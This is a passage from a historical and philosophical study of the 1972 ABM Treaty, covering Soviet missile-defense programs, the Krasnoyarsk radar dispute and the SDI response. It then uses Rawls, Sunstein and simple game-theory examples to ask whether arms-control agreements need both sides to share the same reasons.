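Soviet plans for later systems are harder to reconcile with a shared doctrine. In 1978 the Soviet government approved two more. The A-235 was meant to defend the "Moscow industrial region" against eight to twelve warheads accompanied by decoys, and the A-1035 to defend the country's "main administrative centers and military objects". (The journal version of Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* assigns these tasks to the A-135 and A-235, apparently by mistake.) The A-235 could have been legal if it had kept to 100 launchers near the capital, but the A-1035 would have violated Article I, which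 forbids a defense of the national territory.

In 1978, Safeguard had been closed for two years and Reagan's missile-defense program was five years away, so the Soviet Union was not responding to an American deployment. Someone with influence there still wanted a nationwide defense six years after Soviet negotiators had proposed banning it.

Still, approving a design program did not commit anyone to building the system, and the designers had until 1988 to produce even a preliminary version. The A-1035 is good evidence that the officials who approved it did not object in principle to a national missile defense. It is consistent with a government that accepted the limit while it was behind and kept working on the technology, and also with one whose weapons designers paid little attention to what its diplomats had argued in Helsinki.

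### Air-defense radars and the fear of a quick deployment

American officials worried more about equipment that already existed. In 1973 and 1974 they observed what appeared to be a radar from the SA-5, a long-range antiaircraft system, tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The treaty barred both sides from giving antiaircraft systems the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. American officials raised the matter in 1975 in the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. Soviet officials denied testing an air-defense radar this way and said the treaty allowed them to use such radars for safety and measurement on a test range. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

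That response suggests Moscow thought the treaty was worth a small sacrifice. But its engineers may have already learned what they wanted to know, so the episode is weak evidence of why Moscow valued the limit.

By 1982 the main fear was a *breakout*, in which the Soviets would prepare quietly and then deploy a large defense before the Americans could respond. Soviet engineers were developing a system with transportable radars and above-ground launchers. American analysts thought crews could set up a site in months rather than years. They outlined possible deployments of 500 launchers at Moscow and between 900 and 3,000 elsewhere, and judged that widespread defenses could be in place by the late 1980s or early 1990s.

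The analysts put the chance that the Soviet Union would abandon the treaty and exceed its limits in the 1980s at 10 to 30 percent. Army intelligence put it at 10 percent or less, while the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the analysts' estimate might be too low. Most agencies saw good reasons for the Soviets to stay. The treaty had restrained American defenses while Soviet offensive forces grew, and it left Moscow defended while Washington was not. A widespread system would be expensive and, above all, might provoke a rapid American buildup that would undo Soviet gains.

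The fear of provoking a buildup is the arms-race half of McNamara's argument, but the analysts were guessing at Soviet reasoning.

They also disagreed about whether the system would work. CIA analysts thought that one of its tracking radars, working alone, could do almost nothing in practice to support an interception. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that any Soviet defense deployed in the 1980s would significantly affect the nuclear balance. The low Soviet expectations for the A-135 suggest that the doubters were closer to the truth. Moscow's failure to break out is therefore only modest evidence of commitment, because the defense it declined to build would probably have been poor.

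### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American analysts identified a large, half-built radar near Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. In a report on satellite images, the CIA estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier and judged that the radar was meant to warn of missile attack.

The treaty allows new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A large radar in the interior could help direct interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a government that wanted a national defense might start with them. The Abalakovo radar stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced northeast across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

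The Reagan administration called the Siberian radar "almost certainly" a violation of the treaty, according to the press report *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Some Americans suspected it was worse than a badly placed warning radar. In 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* described it as a possible "battle manager" for a nationwide defense, able to direct interceptors toward warheads and assess whether they had hit.

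The CIA agreed that the radar broke the treaty but doubted that it could do this job. The newspaper article *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* summarized a classified 1984 report that gave three technical reasons: the radar pointed the wrong way to track incoming American ICBMs, used a frequency that nuclear explosions could disrupt, and had only one face, while other Soviet ABM radars had four. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* reported that the agency also told the Senate the radar was "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack.

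The Krasnoyarsk radar faced northeast to cover a gap in the Soviet early-warning network through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire missiles. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that in September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a radar at this site to cover the gap. The radar belonged to the same family as two early-warning radars that the Soviets were legally building at Pechora in the north and Gabala in Azerbaijan.

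The builders would have had to put the radar somewhere like Norilsk to cover the same gap legally, but the Arctic weather there was brutal and construction had no supporting infrastructure. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), quotes Savel'yev and Detinov's explanation in *The Big Five* that, after much internal debate, Defense Minister Ustinov and the General Staff tipped the balance toward the inland site, and "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". Mind.ua's *Stopping Missiles in the Air* adds that work at Pechora had already shown the Soviets how difficult it was to build in the Arctic.

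Soviet officials said the radar fell under the treaty's exception for radars that track objects in space. This was partly true, since the radar would have done some space tracking. But in an internal note of 24 December 1986, Kataev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern approach.

The Soviets continued to deny the violation in public for almost three more years. In 1987 they let Americans tour the unfinished station. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described the visit as a possible way of admitting a mistake without saying so. In July 1988 Soviet officials offered to dismantle the station but still denied a violation (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). They also handed it to the Academy of Sciences. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the American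 secretary of state that Moscow would tear the radar down. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty.

Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed four years to establish the facts (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*), and he implied that the military had misled the leadership. Kataev's note makes this hard to accept for the last three of those years, because an official in the party's defense-industry department had written down the truth by the end of 1986, though it may have taken longer to reach everyone who mattered.

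Some observers saw the radar as a hedge. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* suggested that Moscow could add interceptors later, or stop construction just before completion and demand something in return. Moscow did eventually try to trade the radar for American concessions, but the accounts of the siting decision discuss money and frozen ground, and don't indicate that anyone planned such a trade from the start.

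Neither explanation of the treaty predicts this violation well. A government that signed only out of fear of American defenses had little to gain from giving Washington an excuse to build them. The violation is even harder to reconcile with shared doctrine, because the siting rule assumed that each side would fear the other's preparations for defense. If Ustinov and the General Staff had taken that fear seriously, they should have expected Washington to assume the worst about a radar this size in the middle of Siberia. Savel'yev and Detinov wrote that nobody imagined how serious the political complications would be. The men who chose the site were probably not trying to build a national defense, but they apparently treated the rule as a technicality.

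### The claim of a hidden nationwide defense

In a 1997 book, William Lee, a former American intelligence analyst, argued that Moscow had gone much further and built a nationwide missile defense. In his account, the SA-5 and the newer SA-10, both widely deployed antiaircraft systems, could also intercept warheads, and the early-warning radars supplied the tracking data they needed. If he was right, Soviet leaders broke the treaty's central promise almost from the beginning, and neither their doctrine nor their fear of an arms race restrained them.

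The claim had some support. In the 1982 estimate, the DIA's director held that the Soviets had intended the SA-5 for both roles. He thought that, with data from larger radars, it could provide a limited regional defense against warheads without decoys. The Heritage Foundation's *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* likewise cited Soviet radars and tests of antiaircraft missiles as signs that Moscow might be planning a rapid nationwide deployment. The Soviets had planned a national missile defense, Avrora, before the treaty. Podvig writes that they probably intended the first early-warning radars mainly to support missile defenses.

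But most American agencies rejected the technical case. They judged the SA-5 and SA-10 unsuitable against strategic missiles and thought a secret upgrade could give them at most a marginal capability. Open modification and testing might have done more, but the Americans had not seen the Soviets attempt it.

Lee's argument also depends heavily on the link between the early-warning radars and the interceptors. An antiaircraft battery has very little time to find an incoming warhead by itself, so it needs to know where to look. According to Podvig, the early-warning radars had serious compatibility problems even with the Moscow ABM system, the one defense they certainly served. It is hard to believe that they worked smoothly with antiaircraft batteries all over the country. They also used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters, 15 to 20 times longer than those of the Moscow system's own long-range radars.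 Longer waves suffer more from the blackout that nuclear explosions cause, so these radars would have been poorly suited to guiding a defense during an attack.

The dispute was over what the visible equipment could do, so satellite images do not settle it. Lee could have accepted every item in a CIA imagery report that listed ABM deployment only around Moscow, with testing at Sary Shagan and warning radars on the periphery.

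Soviet internal papers are more useful. On 21 November 1987, shortly before a summit in Washington, six senior officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, advised the party leadership on how to answer American accusations. In *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987) treated the Krasnoyarsk radar as something to bargain over. They dismissed as untrue the charges that the Soviet Union was laying the basis for a territorial defense, giving its air defenses an ABM role and deploying mobile ABM radars. Although the paper was secret, one could object that it prepared negotiators for an argument and might repeat the official line.

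The 1985 memorandum is harder for Lee to explain. Its author stated that two current projects would breach the treaty if deployed, so he was not protecting Moscow's reputation. He described a modest defense of the capital and plans for something better, but did not suggest that the country already had a national defense. A national system good enough to justify breaking the treaty would also have made some of those plans unnecessary. Even the DIA's director wrote in 1982 as though the Soviets had yet to decide on widespread deployment. The evidence against Lee is strong, although some antiaircraft missiles may have had a slight chance of hitting a warhead under favorable conditions.

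### Missiles that could destroy silos

The Soviet buildup of counterforce missiles was much larger and more dangerous than anything Moscow did with interceptors. The Soviets deployed 308 heavy SS-18 missiles, each with ten warheads of at least 500 kilotons, according to Nazarkin. With those 3,080 warheads, a Soviet planner could have aimed two at each of the 1,000 American Minuteman silos and kept more than 1,000 for other targets.

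Like Colin Gray, the 1982 analysts linked this force to the treaty and thought Moscow had signed partly to keep the United States from building an extensive defense of its Minuteman missiles.

If Moscow signed the treaty mainly to support a counterforce plan, its interest in the treaty should have declined as its counterforce advantage became less secure. The DIA's director made roughly this argument in 1982. The Soviets had gained their lead in missiles that could destroy silos, the Americans were about to deploy missiles better able to survive an attack, and Soviet ABM technology had improved. Moscow might therefore decide that the treaty had served most of its purpose.

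Moscow defended the treaty for the rest of the 1980s. This is some evidence against the idea that it wanted the limit chiefly to keep American defenses from blunting a Soviet attack on American silos. The evidence is imperfect, because in 1983 President Reagan gave the Soviets a new reason to want American defenses limited. The Soviet missiles, like the American MIRVs, fit both explanations.

### The Soviet answer to Reagan

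On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for research on a defense that could destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored weapons in space and on the ground. Soviet leaders replied that the United States wanted to be able to strike first and then stop a weakened Soviet retaliation.

The Soviet defense industry was less dismayed. On 15 July 1985 the party and government approved two large programs it had proposed. D-20 covered ground-based missile defenses, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The stated aim was to have the technical means ready by 1995 "in case the deployment of a multi-layered missile defense system would be necessary". The decision did not commit the government to deploying anything.

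The table gives the main projects as they stood in 1985. All except Skif belonged to D-20.

| Project | Purpose | Schedule | Standing under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | Defend Moscow against one or two modern ICBMs | Ready for tests in 1987 | Legal with up to 100 launchers |
| A-235 | Defend the Moscow region | Draft design by 1988, tests in 1995 | Legal within the same limits |
| A-1035 | Defend main administrative and military centers | Preliminary design by 1988 | Design legal, deployment banned |
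| S-550 | Defend especially important sites at short range | Flight tests in 1990, deployment in 1992 | Deployment banned |
| Sambo | Protect ICBM silos, apparently by hitting warheads with metal rods | Prototype in 1987, tests in 1989 | Deployment banned |
| Skif | Attack satellites with a laser in orbit | First flight of a mockup in 1986 | Not an ABM system, but awkward for a government trying to ban weapons in space |

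The 1985 memorandum says that all development complied with the treaty except the S-550 and Sambo, "whose deployment would be inconsistent with the Treaty". Soviet officials were evidently comparing their plans with the text in private, and at least one of them admitted the inconsistency, but they allowed both projects to continue. The memorandum may also have understated the conflict. Podvig describes the S-550 as mobile or at least relocatable, and the treaty bans developing and testing mobile systems as well as deploying them.

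By its stated aim, the July decision counts as preparation to leave the treaty, but much of it was less deliberate than that. The government had approved the A-235 and A-1035 seven years earlier, and Skif dated from 1976. Ministries regrouped old projects under a new program because the American program made funding easier to get. SK-1000 even included the Mir space station and ordinary communications satellites.

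Podvig adds that political and military leaders worried new missile defenses would be destabilizing, but that their concern had almost no effect on the industry's plans, because the industry did not normally consider such things. If that is correct, part of the Soviet leadership held something like the American doctrine in 1985 but could not prevent a program that contradicted it.

In July 1987 the industry and the military presented the leadership with cheaper ways to counter SDI, by getting missiles through an American defense or attacking its satellites. Engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, rotate the missile to spread the heat of a laser, or add better decoys. They studied a version of the heavy R-36M2 missile with eight separate second stages, so that it would present eight targets while still climbing. The government intended to use most of the missile measures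 only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty.

McNamara had predicted this response to a large defense, so the plans support his account of how arms races work. The plans also made the limit less valuable to Moscow. Once Soviet officials were confident that they could defeat SDI cheaply, they had less reason to insist on a ban as a condition of an agreement on offensive arms. This fits the competitive explanation, in which Moscow's interest in the treaty rises and falls with its fear of American defenses.

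### Ten years without withdrawal

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons if both countries promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. Moscow had originally asked for fifteen to twenty. It also wanted to confine missile-defense research to laboratories, while the Reagan administration had adopted a looser reading of the treaty that would allow tests in space. The Americans would promise ten years only if both sides eliminated all their ballistic missiles within that time. Moscow refused because it depended on ICBMs and was far behind in bombers.

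Nazarkin did not know who had come up with the ten-year pledge, but he guessed that it was military and industrial officials who thought ten years would be enough to find reliable ways through an American shield. If he was right, the Soviets were buying time. The period would also have ended about a year after D-20 and SK-1000 were due to produce their technical base, although no document connects the two dates.

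In 1986, Moscow demanded that both sides pledge not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years and then negotiate about what should follow. The treaty had unlimited duration, but either side could leave on six months' notice, and the pledge would have removed that option for both during the ten years. The demand shows that Soviet leaders valued the limit on missile defenses highly in 1986, but it does not show whether they wanted it permanently or only until they could overcome an American defense.

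Soviet leaders reduced their demands over the next three years. In their November 1987 paper, Zaikov and colleagues suggested as a last resort that Moscow dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment in return for the ten-year pledge. In September 1989 Moscow dropped its demand for the pledge. It agreed to sign a treaty cutting strategic arms without it, but reserved the right to leave that treaty if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. Russia did not use that right when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. Declining fear of SDI explains much of this retreat, though Gorbachev also badly wanted the reductions that the dispute was blocking.

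### The flight of Skif-DM

The space laser project is a rare case of Soviet leaders restraining one of their own programs. The industry had hurried to build Skif-DM, a large, partly working mockup of the laser spacecraft. In orbit, it was meant to release targets and track them with a radar and a low-power laser, and to test the exhaust system for a more powerful laser planned for later craft.

By late 1986 the spacecraft was nearly finished, but Gorbachev had just opposed tests of missile defenses in space at the Reykjavik summit. In February 1987 the state commission for the flight canceled the tracking experiments and the exhaust test. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May the rocket worked, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which probably spared Moscow some embarrassment. By September work on the next version had stopped.

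Moscow plainly had an interest in avoiding an obvious contradiction in its negotiating position, whether or not anyone there thought space weapons were dangerous in Soviet hands. But the leaders did give up experiments that their engineers had already prepared and that the industry considered a high priority.

Podvig argues that without limits on missile defense, the Soviet leadership could not resist the industry's demands to match the American effort. Some Soviet systems were close to the prototype stage, and the leaders doubted that they could control what followed. The campaign against SDI was, in his words, "directed against the Soviet program as much as it was directed against SDI".

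This separates the two explanations better than any other conduct after 1972. A government that wanted only to stop a superior American defense would not need a treaty to restrain its own, while one that thought defenses on both sides would make the nuclear balance worse would want such a treaty. However, Podvig infers the motive from program documents and negotiating behavior, not from a statement by Gorbachev. By his account, part of the worry was that very complex systems fail in dangerous ways, which is a reason to distrust such weapons even if the other side doesn't react to them.

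Brezhnev, not Gorbachev, decided to sign the treaty in 1972, and his government also approved the A-1035 and the radar near Krasnoyarsk. If Soviet leaders came to want a limit on their own defenses for reasons like McNamara's, they probably did so more than a decade after signing.

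## Whether agreements need shared reasons

If Soviet leaders came to share McNamara's reasons only in the 1980s, or never did, the ABM Treaty lasted at least its first decade without a doctrine that both countries' leaders held. Lawyers and philosophers have explained how people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. They wrote mainly about judges and citizens, who live under a government that can enforce its rules, so their ideas need some adjustment to apply to two hostile states.

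### Agreeing on the result

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in well-functioning legal systems often try to agree on a particular outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it, without settling the principles behind it. For example, three judges might all rule that the police needed a warrant to search a house, one because she believes in a natural right to privacy, another because he thinks warrants prevent mistakes, and the third because she is following precedent. They can all sign an opinion holding that the police had time to ask for a warrant and didn't.

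Sunstein says that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. He thinks this makes a society more stable and lets people with very different beliefs show each other respect, since nobody has to renounce a worldview to settle a case. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, adds the reverse case, in which people who disagree about larger questions agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech. The ABM Treaty contains both kinds of agreement. Its preamble is a general formula that each government could read in its own way, while its limit of 100 launchers at a site is very specific.

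Sunstein doesn't claim that the strategy always works. Judges who avoid principles may treat similar cases differently without noticing, and people who agree on an outcome may be agreeing on something unjust. Some cases are also too hard to decide without a theory. Washington and Moscow also had no court to settle new kinds of cases, whereas in law a court decides them and the loser normally has to obey.

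The French philosopher Jacques Maritain made a similar point about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. According to V. Bradley Lewis, a fellow at the Catholic University of America, someone asked Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed on a list of rights. He replied that they could agree on the rights "provided no one asks us why".

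Maritain wrote a great deal about the declaration's principles but was not directly involved in making it, according to the historian Samuel Moyn in the Centre for Public Christianity's *On the champions of human rights*. Others at the time thought the reasons themselves were converging. The UNESCO Courier quotes the Indian poet and politician Humayun Kabir, who told a UNESCO survey in 1947–48 that the days of "divergent conceptions of human rights" were "gone for good".

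Even if Maritain was right, he was explaining how people come to agree on a text. The declaration did not bind governments, so a government that disliked a right could vote for the declaration and change nothing at home. The ABM Treaty required each side to give up a weapon while its enemy promised to do the same. Two sides may sign such a treaty without discussing their reasons, but each will still want to know what would make the other break it.

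### Agreements that depend on the balance of power

The political philosopher John Rawls was less confident that an agreement could rest on interests alone. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he used the term *modus vivendi* for an arrangement that opponents accept because each finds it advantageous for now. His standard example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Prudent negotiators write such a treaty so that both sides know neither would gain by violating it. Each state then complies out of self-interest, which includes its interest in a reputation for keeping its word, but is still ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

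Rawls compared this with religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler had a duty to uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, it was only because neither could win, and whichever side became dominant would have stopped tolerating the other.

In an *overlapping consensus*, by contrast, people can hold different deeper beliefs and still keep supporting the arrangement even if their own group becomes dominant. In Rawls's example, one person supports basic liberties because her religion teaches that faith must be free, another because he follows Kant or Mill, and a third because she thinks those liberties are important enough in themselves. Each supports the liberties on their merits, so a shift in power gives none of them a reason to withdraw that support.

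This matters for the ABM Treaty because it separates two questions that people often confuse: whether both sides have the same reason for an agreement, and whether each side would still have its reason if it became stronger. Two governments can share a reason that will not last, such as a lack of money, or have different reasons that both last. McNamara's argument is a prediction about how an opponent will behave, not a moral principle, so a treaty based on it would not be an overlapping consensus in Rawls's sense. But Rawls's test of whether support survives a shift in power still applies.

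Jacqueline Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that Rawls underestimated self-interest. Citizens who care only about their own advantage can keep a democracy stable when power changes hands, because the democratic agreement itself creates and distributes that power. Election losers expect another chance, and winners know that other citizens will resist them if they try to stay in office illegally. Citizens defend their opponents' rights because they may need the same help later.

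Basu explains why her defense of self-interest doesn't extend to treaties. States gain and lose power outside the agreement, and no government stands above them to enforce it. A country that catches its only treaty partner cheating also has to respond alone, because there is no large body of other citizens to take its side. Her argument therefore leaves Rawls's account of treaties mostly intact.

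The naval treaties between the world wars fit that account. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the United States and Britain imposed on Japan a ratio of six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. Japan accepted this in 1922, when it could not have won a building race. In 1934, after growing stronger and more ambitious, it gave notice that it would leave.

### Two governments with different reasons

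An example shows how far two governments can cooperate without a shared reason. Suppose two hostile countries, North and South, are deciding whether to build nationwide missile defenses. Each government scores every possible outcome for each year it lasts, and a higher score is better.

North's leaders believe McNamara's argument about arms races, so they would rather have both countries limit defenses than build them alone. South's leaders have no such theory. They would most like to be the only country with a defense, but they expect a race to be expensive and North's system to be better than theirs.

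| Outcome | North's score | South's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 8 | 6 |
| Only it builds | 5 | 9 |
| Both build | 4 | 3 |
| Only the other builds | 1 | 1 |

The two governments disagree about the best outcome, but both prefer a mutual limit to a race, which is enough for both to want a deal. North values the limit at 8 and the race at 4, and South values them at 6 and 3.

South may still break an agreement, because it would rather build a defense alone than accept a limit. Suppose its leaders plan ten years ahead. If they comply, South gets 6 points a year, or 60 in total. If they cheat, it gets 9 a year until North detects the violation and builds its own defense, and 3 a year after that. Cheating therefore yields 42 points if North takes two years to respond, which is worse than complying, but 72 if North takes seven. At these scores the limit holds as long as North can detect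 a violation and respond within five years.

American analysts estimated that they took at least two years to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar. Building something in response takes longer than noticing a violation, so a government would need to spot construction early.

North's threat to respond is believable because, once South builds, North does better by building too (4 points) than by continuing to limit (1 point). But if North's leaders believed more strongly that defenses are dangerous, and thought a second one would make matters worse, they would score "both build" below "only the other builds" and would not want to carry out the threat. South could then cheat for ten years and collect 90 points. North would need some other response, such as adding offensive missiles.

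A doctrine that only one side holds can make an agreement easier to exploit. If both sides held it, neither would want to be the only one building missile defenses, and the agreement would depend much less on catching cheaters. Governments that share only an interest in the limit need better monitoring than they would with a shared doctrine, and a credible response to violations.

### When defense becomes cheap and effective

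Now suppose engineers in one country learn to build a cheap defense that works. The protection is worth 5 extra points a year to that country whenever it builds. North's leaders still expect South to react by adding missiles and becoming more nervous in a crisis, so they subtract 3 points. South's leaders expect no such reaction. Each column below assumes that only that country has the new technology.

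| Outcome | North, if it has the new defense | South, if it has the new defense |
|---|---|---|
| Both limit | 8 | 6 |
| Only it builds | 7 | 14 |
| Both build | 6 | 8 |
| Only the other builds | 1 | 1 |

If South makes the breakthrough, it leaves the agreement because it now prefers a race to a mutual limit, by 8 to 6. North can't prevent this even by responding on the first day. If North makes the breakthrough, both sides stay. North still prefers the limit to anything it could get by building, and a good defense on North's side gives South even more reason to want the limit.

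But if interceptors became so cheap that South could not afford enough missiles to overwhelm them, North's leaders might stop expecting a reaction. Without the 3-point deduction, they would score a race at 9 and leave the agreement too. McNamara's argument depends on facts about cost and behavior, so a government can sincerely accept it and still abandon it when those facts change.

The United States left the treaty in 2002, while Russia wanted to keep it. The American lead in technology had grown, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so Washington had less reason to fear an arms race with Moscow. Either South's reasoning or North's without the deduction would lead to withdrawal, so the decision doesn't show which of them American leaders had been following.

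South's decision to leave also depends on whether it believes North would react to a new defense. Suppose a group of South's scientists persuaded its leaders that North would. The leaders would take off the same 3 points and score a race at 5 instead of 8. South would then want to keep the limit, although its goals had not changed. It would still be tempted to cheat, since building alone would be worth 11 points, and North would have to respond in well under two years to deter it.

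This supports Adler's point that interests depend partly on theories. Moscow could have acted from interest and also absorbed an American idea, so evidence of self-interest is not evidence against the influence of ideas.

But the example also shows why it is still useful to distinguish the two explanations. South wanted the original limit because a race would be expensive and North was ahead. This required beliefs about prices and engineering, but not McNamara's theory. Without that theory, a better interceptor is enough to change South's mind, but if South has accepted it, South also needs evidence that North won't react.

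A government could also stay for the sake of its relationship with the other side. Basu, borrowing a term from the political theorist Danielle Allen, calls self-interest "equitable" when people care enough about keeping a relationship going to make sure that others also benefit from it. If South's leaders thought that by leaving they would lose 3 points a year in trade and calmer relations, they would stay without believing anything about arms races. Cameron's account of the 1972 agreements gives such motives a large role. They can't explain everything, because both governments stayed in the treaty even when relations between Washington and Moscow became much worse around 1980.

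### Common definitions

North and South also have to agree on what counts as building a defense. Suppose South tests an antiaircraft radar against a missile, believing the agreement allows it. North concludes that South has begun building a defense and starts its own, and South responds by building one too. North then gets 4 points a year instead of 8, and South gets 3 instead of 6, although both wanted the limit and neither knowingly broke it. The dispute over the SA-5 radar in the 1970s could have gone this way if the two governments had not discussed it.

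Rawls thought that an agreement on principles of justice was worthless without agreed rules for judging evidence, because people would have no common way to tell whether anyone was following the principles. Basu makes the related point that citizens of a democracy can act together against a government that breaks the rules only if they agree on what breaking them means. Two states need such agreement even more, since they can't settle a disagreement by majority vote.

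A shared doctrine would help the two sides decide whether the treaty's definitions covered equipment nobody had thought of when it was written. They could ask which reading better served their common purpose, whereas sides with different purposes would have to bargain over each new device. But a common purpose often won't give a clear answer. *The Purposes of Arms Control* reports that some scholars argue nobody can readily divide weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds. Two sincere believers in McNamara's argument could look at the same radar and disagree about whether it was a warning system or the start of a national defense.

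Governments can also agree on definitions without agreeing on reasons. North and South can agree on what a launcher is and count up to 100 of them, whatever each thinks about arms races. They will probably need to put more of the details in writing than governments with a common purpose would.

Negotiators can leave some definitions vague and still get a treaty signed. Vagueness may even help, since each side can tell its own officials that the text permits what they want to do. Disputes arise later, when one side acts on its reading of the text and the other objects.

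### Common knowledge of what each side will tolerate

Even with clear definitions, the limit can fail if one side misjudges the other. Suppose North would respond to cheating within two years, but South's leaders think it would take seven. They cheat, expecting 72 points over ten years, and end up with 42, which is 18 fewer than they would have got by complying. North's readiness to respond quickly didn't deter them because they didn't know about it.

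This is why Rawls wrote that the balance of advantage in a treaty should be "public knowledge". Each side has to know how the other will respond to a violation, and know that the other is aware of this. Otherwise a government may mistake its opponent's confidence for a sign that the opponent is already cheating.

Two governments that agreed completely about the dangers of missile defense could still end up in a race because neither trusted the other to limit. Suppose South's leaders adopt all of North's original scores, so that both governments prefer a mutual limit to every other outcome. If they have to decide at the same time, each must guess what the other will do. A government that thinks the other is only 40 percent likely to limit expects 3.8 points from limiting and 4.4 from building, so it builds. With these scores, each government will limit only if it thinks the other is at least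 50 percent likely to do the same.

Political scientists call arrangements that produce such expectations *regimes*. In his notes to *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler quotes Stephen Krasner's definition of an international regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures around which "actors' expectations converge". Robert Jervis argued that states have weaker incentives to build regimes in security than in other fields, because no authority protects them from each other. Joseph Nye replied that states do build partial security regimes. Through a series of agreements, each side can come to expect that the other will answer restraint with restraint, supply the information needed to check compliance, and keep talking in a crisis.

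Governments can form these expectations through experience, without coming to think alike. A Soviet official who thought American theories of stability were nonsense could still learn from several years of meetings which activities the Americans would ignore and which they would formally complain about.

### What signing requires and what lasting requires

Two governments can agree to limit arms without sharing the same reasons. Both must prefer the limit to the arms race they would otherwise expect. They need definitions clear enough to tell roughly what they are giving up, and each must expect to detect serious cheating in time to respond. They can leave much else for later.

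The limit can last only if the two sides agree much more fully on definitions and on what each will tolerate. Otherwise, honest disagreements and bad guesses can start the arms race that both wanted to avoid. Governments need this agreement whether or not they share a doctrine, although a shared doctrine makes some disputes easier to settle.

Shared reasons become important when one side finds that it could win an arms race. The weaker side will usually still want the limit, so the outcome depends on whether the stronger side has a reason to keep it that still holds when it is ahead. Only the stronger side needs such a reason, but nobody signing a long-term treaty can be sure which side that will be, so each has an interest in the other having one. An American official who didn't care what Soviet leaders believed in 1972 was therefore assuming that the Soviet Union would stay behind in missile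 defense technology.

Governments may come to share reasons for an agreement after they sign it. Rawls thought a modus vivendi could slowly become an overlapping consensus. In his account, people first accept an arrangement reluctantly because the alternative is worse, as Europeans accepted toleration after the Reformation. Most people never work out exactly how the arrangement fits with their deeper beliefs, but they come to value what it does for them, and their trust grows as they see others doing their part. If they later find that the arrangement conflicts with their beliefs, they may revise the beliefs.

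Some Soviet leaders seem to have wanted a limit on their own missile-defense industry in the 1980s, after living with the treaty for more than a decade. Rawls would expect this order, with the agreement coming first and support for its limits later. But he was describing citizens who grow up under the same institutions over generations, whereas the A-1035, the Krasnoyarsk radar and Reagan's SDI all began within eleven years of the treaty's signing.

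## What the treaty's text settled and what it left in dispute

Most of the ABM Treaty's rules concerned equipment that the other side could see or count, so officials could apply them without agreeing on why missile defenses were dangerous. The main exception, a rule for weapons that did not yet exist, led in 1985 to the most serious dispute over the treaty's meaning.

### Rules about equipment

Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and describes it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The Americans insisted on this kind of definition. According to Burr, Gerard Smith warned Semenov in September 1971 that without one, they might find they had limited only launchers, interceptors and radars, not ABM systems. The Soviets resisted, perhaps because they feared the wording would restrict improvements to their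 antiaircraft missiles. The two sides agreed on the wording even though each was thinking about the weapons it wanted to restrict or protect.

Article V bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land. It does not restrict research, because neither government could monitor the other's laboratories. The Arms Control Association says the ban was understood to apply once equipment moved from the laboratory to field tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) contains the statements the delegations exchanged to settle what "mobile" meant. The Americans said the ban ruled out any launcher or radar that was not a permanent, fixed type, and in April 1972 the Soviets replied that there was a general common understanding on this. Someone who shared McNamara's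 doctrine could support the ban because a country could expand a mobile defense quickly. A Soviet planner who simply feared American technology could also support it, because the Americans were more likely to put a defense in space.

The treaty restricted radars by location and by a numerical limit on their power and size. New early-warning radars had to stand on the border and face outward. Satellite photographs were enough to check this rule, which Moscow broke near Krasnoyarsk. Most other large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, were limited to a "potential" of three million, calculated by multiplying average power in watts by antenna area in square meters. A radar with a 300-square-meter antenna, for example, could emit an average of up to 10 kilowatts.

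The Soviets first proposed banning radars as capable as the smaller modern radar at each side's ABM sites. Garthoff objected that this was imprecise and would set unequal limits, since the two countries' radars differed. The negotiators instead set a numerical limit. They also declared that, for the treaty's purposes, the smaller of the two large radars allowed at a missile field had a potential of three million. They could agree on these terms without a theory of how radars affect stability.

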